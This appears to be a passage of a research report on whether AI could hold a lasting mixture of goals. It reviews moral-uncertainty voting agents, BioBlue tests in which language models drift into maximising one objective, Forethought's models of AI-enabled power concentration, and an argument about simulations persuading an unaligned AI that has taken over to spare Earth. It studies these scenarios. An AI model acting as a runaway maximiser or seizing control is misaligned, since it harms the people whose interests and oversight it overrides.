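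The harder objection is that these are stated preferences. Consistent answers might come from a goal that also guides the model's actions, or the model might have learned to play one consistent character when asked hypothetical questions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the fitted function predicts what the model does when its choices have consequences, and they could only test this at small scales.

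### Agents that vote among moral theories

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden goals by specifying an agent's goals themselves. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, did this with simple simulated agents facing versions of the trolley problem, where someone must choose whether to harm one person to save several others. The designer gives each moral theory a credence and a function that scores actions and outcomes. The agent then learns by trial and error to act on a compromise between the theories.

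The simplest compromise is to add up the theories' scores, weighted by credence, but the result then depends on the scale each theory uses. Ecoffet and Lehman proposed instead that each theory's influence should be proportional to its credence, whatever its scale, and tested two voting rules that aim for this.

Under Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. At each step, a sub-agent for each theory votes for or against the available actions. The system multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and chooses the action with the highest total. The rule is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its strategy alone, and is different from the Nash bargaining rule.

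A theory with 40% credence can win many of the decisions by concentrating its votes. Suppose 100 galaxies are allocated one at a time, and each theory starts with 100 votes. If the theory with 60% credence casts one vote on each galaxy, its weighted vote is 0.6 everywhere. The other theory can win 66 galaxies by dividing its votes equally among them, which gives it a weighted vote of just over 0.6 on each. The larger theory would then move its own votes, and the smaller one would move again. This may partly explain why Ecoffet and Lehman often found it difficult to reach a stable equilibrium.

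If there is only one vote on the whole universe, both theories use their entire voting budget and the one with more credence wins outright. Nash voting also has a flaw the paper calls No Compromise: an action can't win if it isn't any theory's first choice. An even split of the universe isn't the first choice of either of two linear value systems, so it could lose even if it was on the ballot. The rule can also ignore stakes, because a theory gains nothing by using less of its budget on a series of decisions that matter very little by its standards.

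These flaws come from tactical voting, which variance voting prevents by calculating each theory's vote from its actual preferences. The agent picks the action with the highest total of

credence × (value of the action − average value of all actions) / σ

for all the theories. Here σ measures how widely a theory's values typically vary between actions, so dividing by it puts the theories on a common scale.

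Variance voting can choose a compromise. Suppose the options are to give everything to utilitarianism, everything to a satiable value system, or 95% to utilitarianism and 5% to the satiable system, which is enough to satisfy it almost completely. Even with only 10% credence in utilitarianism, the 95/5 option wins, scoring 0.69 against 0.50 for giving everything to the satiable system. But as Ecoffet and Lehman note, variance voting is a weighted sum once each value system's standard deviation (σ) is fixed. Between two linear value systems, it therefore gives everything to the one with more credence, and an even split can win only if the credences are tied.

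It is also sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which rates plan A one point above plan B, and 40% in a rival theory that rates B one point above A. A wins. Now add plan C, an atrocity that utilitarianism rates ten points below B and the rival rates halfway between A and B. C cannot win, but it raises the utilitarian σ from 0.5 to about 5, which makes A's lead over B count for much less, so B wins. Because Ecoffet and Lehman average σ² over all the situations the agent can meet, a rare atrocity would have less effect, but an agent that often had terrible options would still give utilitarianism less influence over its ordinary choices.

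In their experiments, Ecoffet and Lehman found Nash voting more resistant to this problem. Some flaw is unavoidable, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule without randomness can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of these are that adding an option shouldn't change the choice between the existing ones, and that an action should lose if every theory prefers the same alternative. Only a rule that lets one theory decide everything satisfies both.

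The agents kept several goals throughout training because the goals were separate pieces of code and training did not change them. So the work gives no reason to think that a mixture of goals inside a neural network would last. It does show that a designer who could specify every goal and credence exactly would still have to choose a voting rule, and that this choice could decide whether a minority theory got most of the universe or nothing.

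### Language models that stop balancing

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether a language model can balance goals stated in plain English over many decisions. It uses two small models that are now several generations old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four simple games ten times, for 100 steps per run, and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

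The game closest to this report's question has two objectives with logarithmic returns. At each step, the model divides up to ten units between them. One objective starts with a total of 110 and the other with 120, and there is a growing penalty if the totals drift apart. The instructions include a note that returns diminish and, in some runs, a hint that balancing the totals helps. With equal weights, the best policy is to even out the totals and then give each objective five units per step, so that both finish at about 615.

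In one run without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even allocations, then shifted towards the first objective and gave it all ten units from the eleventh step on. The totals finished at 1,076 and 154. By the game's formulas, the last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 for the neglected objective, and the penalty for imbalance at that step was 460. GPT-4o mini did much the same in a run with the hint, finishing with totals of 125 and 1,105.

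Two further games involve homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two, they sometimes drove one far above its target, even though the two were independent and did not compete. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then let one climb to 227 above its target. In another run, one quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target. Near the end of that run, taking 325 units earned the model 325 points and a penalty of nearly 110,000.

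In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that without the hint both models "frequently" maximised one objective and completely neglected the other, but neither the paper nor the forum post about it gives an overall failure rate. The hint improved performance considerably, though occasional failures remained, and in some runs the models succeeded to the end. The researchers did not average the runs because failures began at different steps and favoured different objectives, so an average could look balanced when the individual runs were not. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but a count of failed runs would have avoided the problem and made the results much easier to interpret.

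The paper also counts as flawed some runs that a utilitarian would welcome. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hint alternated between 5/5 and 6/4 almost throughout. The objective that received less got 45% of the units, and the total harvest reward was only about 0.2% below the best possible.

### Hidden maximisers or number patterns

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models' failures systematically resemble those of an optimiser with a single unbounded goal, and so aren't just incoherence. They say they are describing the behaviour, not making a claim about its cause. If the models really did have such a goal, that would be bad news for anyone hoping to build a lasting mixture of goals.

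The tendency of language models to continue number patterns could explain the published runs at least as well as maximisation does. In the run where GPT-4o mini abandoned the first objective, its allocations to the second rose one at a time from 5 to 10, the most the rules allowed, and stayed there. In the run that ended almost 11,000 above target, the amounts rose in steps of five from 15 to 325. In the run that reached 227 above target, the amounts near the end went 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, a countdown that fits a continued number series but not maximisation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose include this explanation among their hypotheses as "self-imitation drift" and think it could explain part of the runaway behaviour.

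They also hypothesise that training adds up different rewards linearly, which makes one-sided solutions good enough. They note that Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants used a linear weighting of the two. They suggest training models with functions that have diminishing returns, but they didn't train any models to test this. But the rewards in the balancing game already had diminishing returns, so a model that simply added them up would have balanced the objectives. If linear training caused the imbalance, it must have given the models a general habit of favouring one objective, strong enough to override the rewards in the game.

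Models also fail at long tasks for reasons unrelated to their goals. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs and found that the success rate falls geometrically with the number of steps, as it would if each step carried the same risk of a fatal error. On the agentic task, every model went from near-perfect success to near zero within sixteen steps. At a 1% risk per step, 37% of runs would get through 100 steps without a fatal error. This could explain why the BioBlue models did well at first and failed later, but not why they managed one quantity for 100 steps and struggled with two.

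*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents, reports a less regular pattern in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which its performance collapses and rarely recovers. These collapses have no clear link to how full the model's working memory is. The survey treats goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given, as a separate problem from declining accuracy. A test of mixed goals would also need to separate the two, for example by asking the model halfway through which objective is behind and what it is trying to achieve. If the model answers correctly but keeps adding to the larger total, its problem is something other than losing track of the totals.

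Losing count is the less worrying possibility for an AI that could manage galaxies, because a few lines of ordinary code can play the balancing game perfectly, and such an AI could write and follow that code. The models in BioBlue received their objectives only as prompt instructions, so their failures show how badly a small language model can carry out a compromise someone else specified. An AI that valued both objectives for their own sake would have a reason to notice the imbalance and correct it.

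## Who would choose the goals, and how likely a split is

Even if developers learned how to give an AI several lasting goals, the people in charge would have to want to do so. Mau expected that they would, because the team's members would press for a compromise, and outsiders might press for a broader one. Stein-Perlman expected the company's leaders, or whoever deployed the system, to decide what it promotes, rather than the team. He said he should learn more about this, since the one person in the industry he had asked thought that employees do have power.

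Employees have this power only while the company needs them. They can threaten to leave if they find the planned goals outrageous, but the threat would be weaker if AI did most of the research.

### How far power might concentrate

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) describes several ways advanced AI could leave fewer people in control. A small group inside an AI company or a government might use AI to seize power. Automation might shift income from workers to the owners of capital, which is much more unequally distributed than labour. Or one country might come to dominate the world, so that only its citizens or rulers had a say. The number of people left with power could range from perhaps a dozen after a coup to hundreds of millions in a dominant democracy.

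A handful of companies now train the most capable models, and each writes its own specification. In October 2026, Forethought argued that the United States' real advantage over China in AI is having about nine times as much computing power, not a lead of a few months. But several American companies share that computing power, so the advantage doesn't show that one group will choose the goals of the most powerful AI.

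A division of space could also last without any pluralist AI. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart and a defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. Groups with different values could then keep whatever they reached first, each with its own single-minded AI. The same advantage would also protect a single group that reached everything first.

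### How the number of powerholders changes the outcome

*The value of moral diversity* includes a simple model of how the value of the future depends on the number of powerholders, the people who shape it. Some are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. Others are rivals, who want just as many galaxies for something that bodhisattvas consider mostly worthless, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness. Most are easygoers, who want a good life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

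In the model, the powerholders auction off the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant ones cheaply. If everyone has the same budget, B bodhisattvas and R rivals achieve

B / (B + R)

of the possible value. Because the easygoers sell, nobody behaves like Bob, who held on to half of the universe when Alice had nothing to offer him.

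A total utilitarian can apply the model by counting utilitarians who share their idea of wellbeing as bodhisattvas and all other utilitarians as rivals.

Let p be the rate of utilitarians in the population from which the powerholders come, and q the rate of rivals. With N powerholders, the expected share of the possible value is

[1 − (1 − p − q)^N] × p / (p + q)

The first factor is the chance that at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies. The second is the share that utilitarians can then expect. In Forethought's example, p and q are both one in 10,000, which gives these results:

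| Powerholders | Chance that utilitarians get all the distant galaxies | Chance that utilitarians and rivals divide them | Expected share of the possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 40% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99.99% | 50% |

At first, each additional powerholder adds another chance of including a utilitarian, so the expected share grows almost in proportion to the number of powerholders. It levels off at a half because adding powerholders then brings in utilitarians and rivals at the same rate. Adding more after that only makes the outcome more predictable. A split between the two groups is very unlikely with 1,000 powerholders and almost certain with 100,000.

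Nobody knows the real rates. Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, 10–50% of those might reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those might start with the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from one in a million to one in four. "Right" means whatever the essay's author would endorse on reflection, which need not be total utilitarianism.

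Because the uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same expected value, up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders. But this assumes that rivals are not vastly more common than bodhisattvas. If a tenth of all people are rivals and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the expected share levels off at 0.1% once there are a few dozen powerholders.

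More powerholders also make it more likely that one of them is a "destroyer", who would wreck the future, for instance by starting a wasteful race through space. If one person in a million is a destroyer, and a single one reduces the value of the future to zero, the expected share is about 45% with 100,000 powerholders and 18% with a million, with the other rates unchanged. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that anyone could do so much damage alone, since the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting a destroyer leave the solar system.

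Taking these effects together, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It suspects the best number is actually higher, because its model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it.

In the model, powerholders also differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. A group that took over from inside an AI company would be much more alike, so a hundred of its members might be little more diverse than a few strangers. For a utilitarian, this could be good or bad. If one in twenty people at the company were utilitarians, a hundred powerholders would probably include several, but if the company attracted none, even a thousand powerholders would include none.

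### Shared goods and better reflection

A diversity of goals can help utilitarians even when nearly everyone else's favourite goal competes with theirs. Suppose each person values a unit of spending on their own favourite goal at 1 and a unit spent on some shared good, such as happy lives, at a much smaller number m. If N people each move one unit to the shared good, each gives up 1 and gains m × N, so they all benefit if N is greater than 1/m. If m is 1/1,000, the deal needs more than 1,000 people.

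Forethought notes that a larger population can also encourage side deals. Suppose twenty people each value copies of themselves at 1, the glory of their nation at 0.8 and pure bliss at 0.11. If all twenty fund bliss, each gains 2.2 for every unit they give up. If ten of them come from the same nation, however, those ten can fund its glory and gain 8 each. (Forethought's own example has only two people from each nation. They would gain just 1.6 from national glory, so they should still prefer bliss.)

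Other people can also change what a ruler wants. A dictator might have only flatterers and dependants to talk to, while ideologically diverse equals would challenge one another. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one. A larger group might still help if it included someone who championed a rare but important moval view. But a few powerholders might ask their AIs to make the best case for every known value system, in which case such a champion would add little.

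### What people want when they are enormously rich

The number of rivals depends on what people want once they have far more than they need. According to the abundance argument, wealth will make them altruistic, because selfish desires are easy to satisfy and altruistic ones are not.

Suppose someone's utility is ln x + y/1,000,000, where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y is the number they spend on others. An extra dollar adds about 1/x if they spend it on themselves and 1/1,000,000 if they spend it on others, so they keep the first million dollars and give away the rest. They give away 90% of a $10 million fortune and 99.99% of a $10 billion one. If their altruism were a thousand times weaker, they would keep the first billion. The people who decide how to use space may be millions or billions of times richer than people are today, so even very weak altruism could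 lead them to spend most of their wealth on others.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that no selfish desire is as hard to satisfy as altruism. Forethought suggests that the desire for status might be. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive has no use for more money once they are. But when many people want this, each has to keep trying to overtake the others, so together they can use any amount of wealth.

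Today's billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Forethought also finds very little correlation between wealth and the proportion people give, and possibly a negative one within rich countries. This is only weak evidence against the abundance argument. The 6% figure compares one year's donations with one year's hypothetical income, so a billionaire who is saving to give more later looks selfish.

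Patience might help altruists gain influence. People who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more, so they should own a growing share of wealth. But they could be saving for any cause, including their own glory, and the most important decisions might come before their savings have had time to grow.

If the correct moral view is linear, its influence depends on what share of people with linear preferences hold it. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. This amounts to assuming that about a tenth of everyone has such preferences. If one person in 10,000 is an altruist of the right kind, these altruists would start with 0.1% of the resources held by people with linear preferences.

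With the same number of altruists, the auction example gave 50%. The results differ by a factor of 500 because the guess implies about a thousand times as many rivals. Neither figure comes from a survey, and both concern people's preferences rather than an AI's goals.

### Whether everyone might come to agree

Compromise would also be unnecessary if everyone converged on the same goals, as Stein-Perlman thought might happen. Mau conceded that this might be more likely than it had seemed. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* went further and thought that, under good conditions, even a global dictator would probably work out what is valuable and pursue it.

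Forethought disagrees, arguing that some of today's moral agreement exists only because unusual views bring social penalties. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge much more as they reflect further, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

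Even if superintelligent advisers could discover a true morality, that would not guarantee agreement either. It might seem alien to most people. If moral beliefs don't motivate people by themselves, a ruler could learn the truth and ignore it. If moral beliefs do motivate, a ruler who likes their present goals has a reason to avoid learning the truth.

This makes complete convergence, one of Stein-Perlman's two alternatives to compromise, doubtful. It does not count against the other, a single ruler. If everyone did converge on utilitarianism, the AI would be fully utilitarian rather than having a mixture of values.

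### Trade between separate worlds

Mau had a more speculative reason to expect compromise even under a single ruler. The ruler might trade with agents in worlds it can never contact, such as other branches of history under some interpretations of quantum mechanics. In such "acausal trade", each side does something for the other because it predicts that the other will do the same. A commenter in a discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* thought that several leading theories of rational choice support acausal trade. The commenter added that an agent who considers only the effects of its own actions could still take part in a version that uses simulations.

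*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes such a version. In worlds where people succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, their descendants run many convincing simulations of civilisations in which an unaligned AI has just taken over. If the simulated AI binds itself to leave humans alone on Earth, they reward it with ten real planets. An unaligned AI in a real world can't tell at first whether it is in one of these simulations. A paperclip maximiser that spares Earth loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should spare Earth if it thinks the chance of a simulation is above one in eleven.

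Soares had argued that theories of rational choice do not justify expecting such generosity. An AI has a reason to keep a bargain only if the other side's behaviour depends on whether the AI will keep it. If people released a paperclip maximiser in exchange for half the universe but could not tell whether it would keep its word, they would get nothing, because it could make twice as many paperclips by breaking the deal.

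Matolcsi accepts this but thinks that an advanced civilisation could check what a simulated AI does. He quotes three further objections from Soares. The first is that the worlds where humanity succeeds may be too rare to offer much in trade. If success required 75 fair quantum coin tosses to land the right way, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would succeed, and everything the survivors had would hardly be enough to trade for one star for the others. Soares also doubted that the survivors could guess what each unaligned AI wanted, since one might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. Finally, he thought the survivors would rather use the resources on their own world.

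Matolcsi replies that the branches could have separated 200 years ago, which leaves much more time for events to go differently. The survivors also don't need to guess an AI's goals, because they can let it use the ten planets largely as it likes. He expects that some people would give up resources to save families in other worlds, and says he would too.

Matolcsi's replies make it more plausible that an AI would spare one planet, but this does very little for utilitarians. He calls the exchange a bad deal for a total utilitarian, since it gives up the use of ten planets to save one. He also agrees with Soares that nobody could get half of the universe this way by offering less than half in return.

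Two rulers with linear goals have little to gain from exchanging halves of their worlds. If a utilitarian AI and a paperclip maximiser each ruled a world of the same size, they would produce one world's worth of wellbeing and one world's worth of paperclips between them, whether or not they traded. Any risk that the other side would break the deal would make trading worse than not trading.

A sole ruler with satiable goals could gain much more. Suppose it wants a few planets of thriving humans in every world, and a utilitarian AI rules another world. The utilitarian AI could set aside those planets in its own world, and in return the first ruler could use nearly all its galaxies for wellbeing. Mau considered something like this, but then noticed that it didn't clearly favour partly utilitarian AI over fully utilitarian AI, which would be the other party to such trades. Stein-Perlman suspected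 that agents with satiable goals might not be very interested in them. The ruler in this example would have to care about people in a world it can never observe, and many people may not.

### When partly utilitarian AI matters more

Suppose a partly utilitarian AI is k times as likely as a fully utilitarian one and produces a fraction f of the value that the fully utilitarian one would. It then contributes f × k times as much to the expected value of the future, so it contributes more if f × k is greater than 1. With Mau's guess of one half for f, it has to be more than twice as likely. If f is a tenth, it has to be more than ten times as likely.

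By the end of the thread, Mau suspected that neither kind of AI mattered more than ten times as much as the other. That puts f × k between 0.1 and 10. If f is one half, k is between 0.2 and 20, so Mau's final position allows partly utilitarian AI to be anywhere from one-fifth to 20 times as likely as fully utilitarian AI.

Much of this range could come from uncertainty about how many people will have power. Suppose an AI carries out the division that the auction would produce, and utilitarians and rivals each make up one in 10,000 people. When both groups are present, utilitarians get half of the distant galaxies on average, so f is one half. With 1,000 powerholders, a division is about a tenth as likely as a utilitarian monopoly. With 10,000, it is 1.7 times as likely, and with 100,000, it is about 22,000 times as likely. k passes 2 at around 11,000 powerholders.

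In the model, k is zero with one powerholder only because each person has a single overriding interest. A real ruler might care about several things and build an AI that does too.

The product f × k compares two totals, but someone deciding whether to campaign for pluralism also needs to know what kind of AI a pluralist one would replace. Adding utilitarianism to an AI that would otherwise have none of it gains f, while adding other goals to an AI that would otherwise be fully utilitarian loses 1 − f. If f is one half, these are equal, so the campaign does good on balance if it replaces the first kind of AI more often than the second. If f is a tenth, it has to replace the first kind more than nine times as often. Since few people are total utilitarians, a company's default plan is much more likely to leave utilitarianism out than to make it the only goal, which favours the campaign even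 at fairly low values of f.

### Whether futures cluster near zero and near the best

The case for pluralism would be much weaker if almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, calls this claim Dichotomy. One reason to believe it, suggested by Bostrom, is that sufficiently good civilisations might keep improving until they approach the best possible path. Another is that the best uses of resources might be more than a thousand times better than almost all the others, so only a civilisation devoted to them would achieve much.

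Forethought is agnostic about whether the best uses are that much better, but argues that Dichotomy would not follow even if they were. Different groups might control different parts of space. If only some of them pursued the best uses, the future's value could fall anywhere between zero and the maximum, depending on how much those groups controlled. Mau's divided universe is an example. The value would also fall in between if some groups improved steadily while others never did.

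Uncertainty is another reason to doubt Dichotomy. Suppose you think there is an even chance that every future scores either 0 or 1, and otherwise that futures are spread evenly between the two. The probability of a score between 0.1 and 0.9 is then 40%. Forethought acknowledges that this reasoning is too simple if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, but finds no reliable way to compare the stakes.

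The answer can affect decisions about concentrated power. In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 1, the government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone who believed in Dichotomy, and therefore looked only at the risk of catastrophe, would still choose the government.

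A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, replied that most ways of locking in the world's values or institutions early would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. The commenter granted an exception for a future in which the universe is split equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. This objection concerns how common futures of intermediate value are, while the paper's argument about division shows only that they are possible.

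In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* brought him closer to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%. Forethought defines survival here as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century.

The 5–10% is the average value of the futures in which humanity survives, judged by whatever moral view is correct rather than specifically by total utilitarianism. It is not the probability of a pluralist AI, and it is consistent with very different estimates of that probability. An average of 7% could come from a 7% chance of a nearly perfect future, or from a 14% chance that an AI divides the universe and uses half of it perfectly, with almost no value otherwise in either case.
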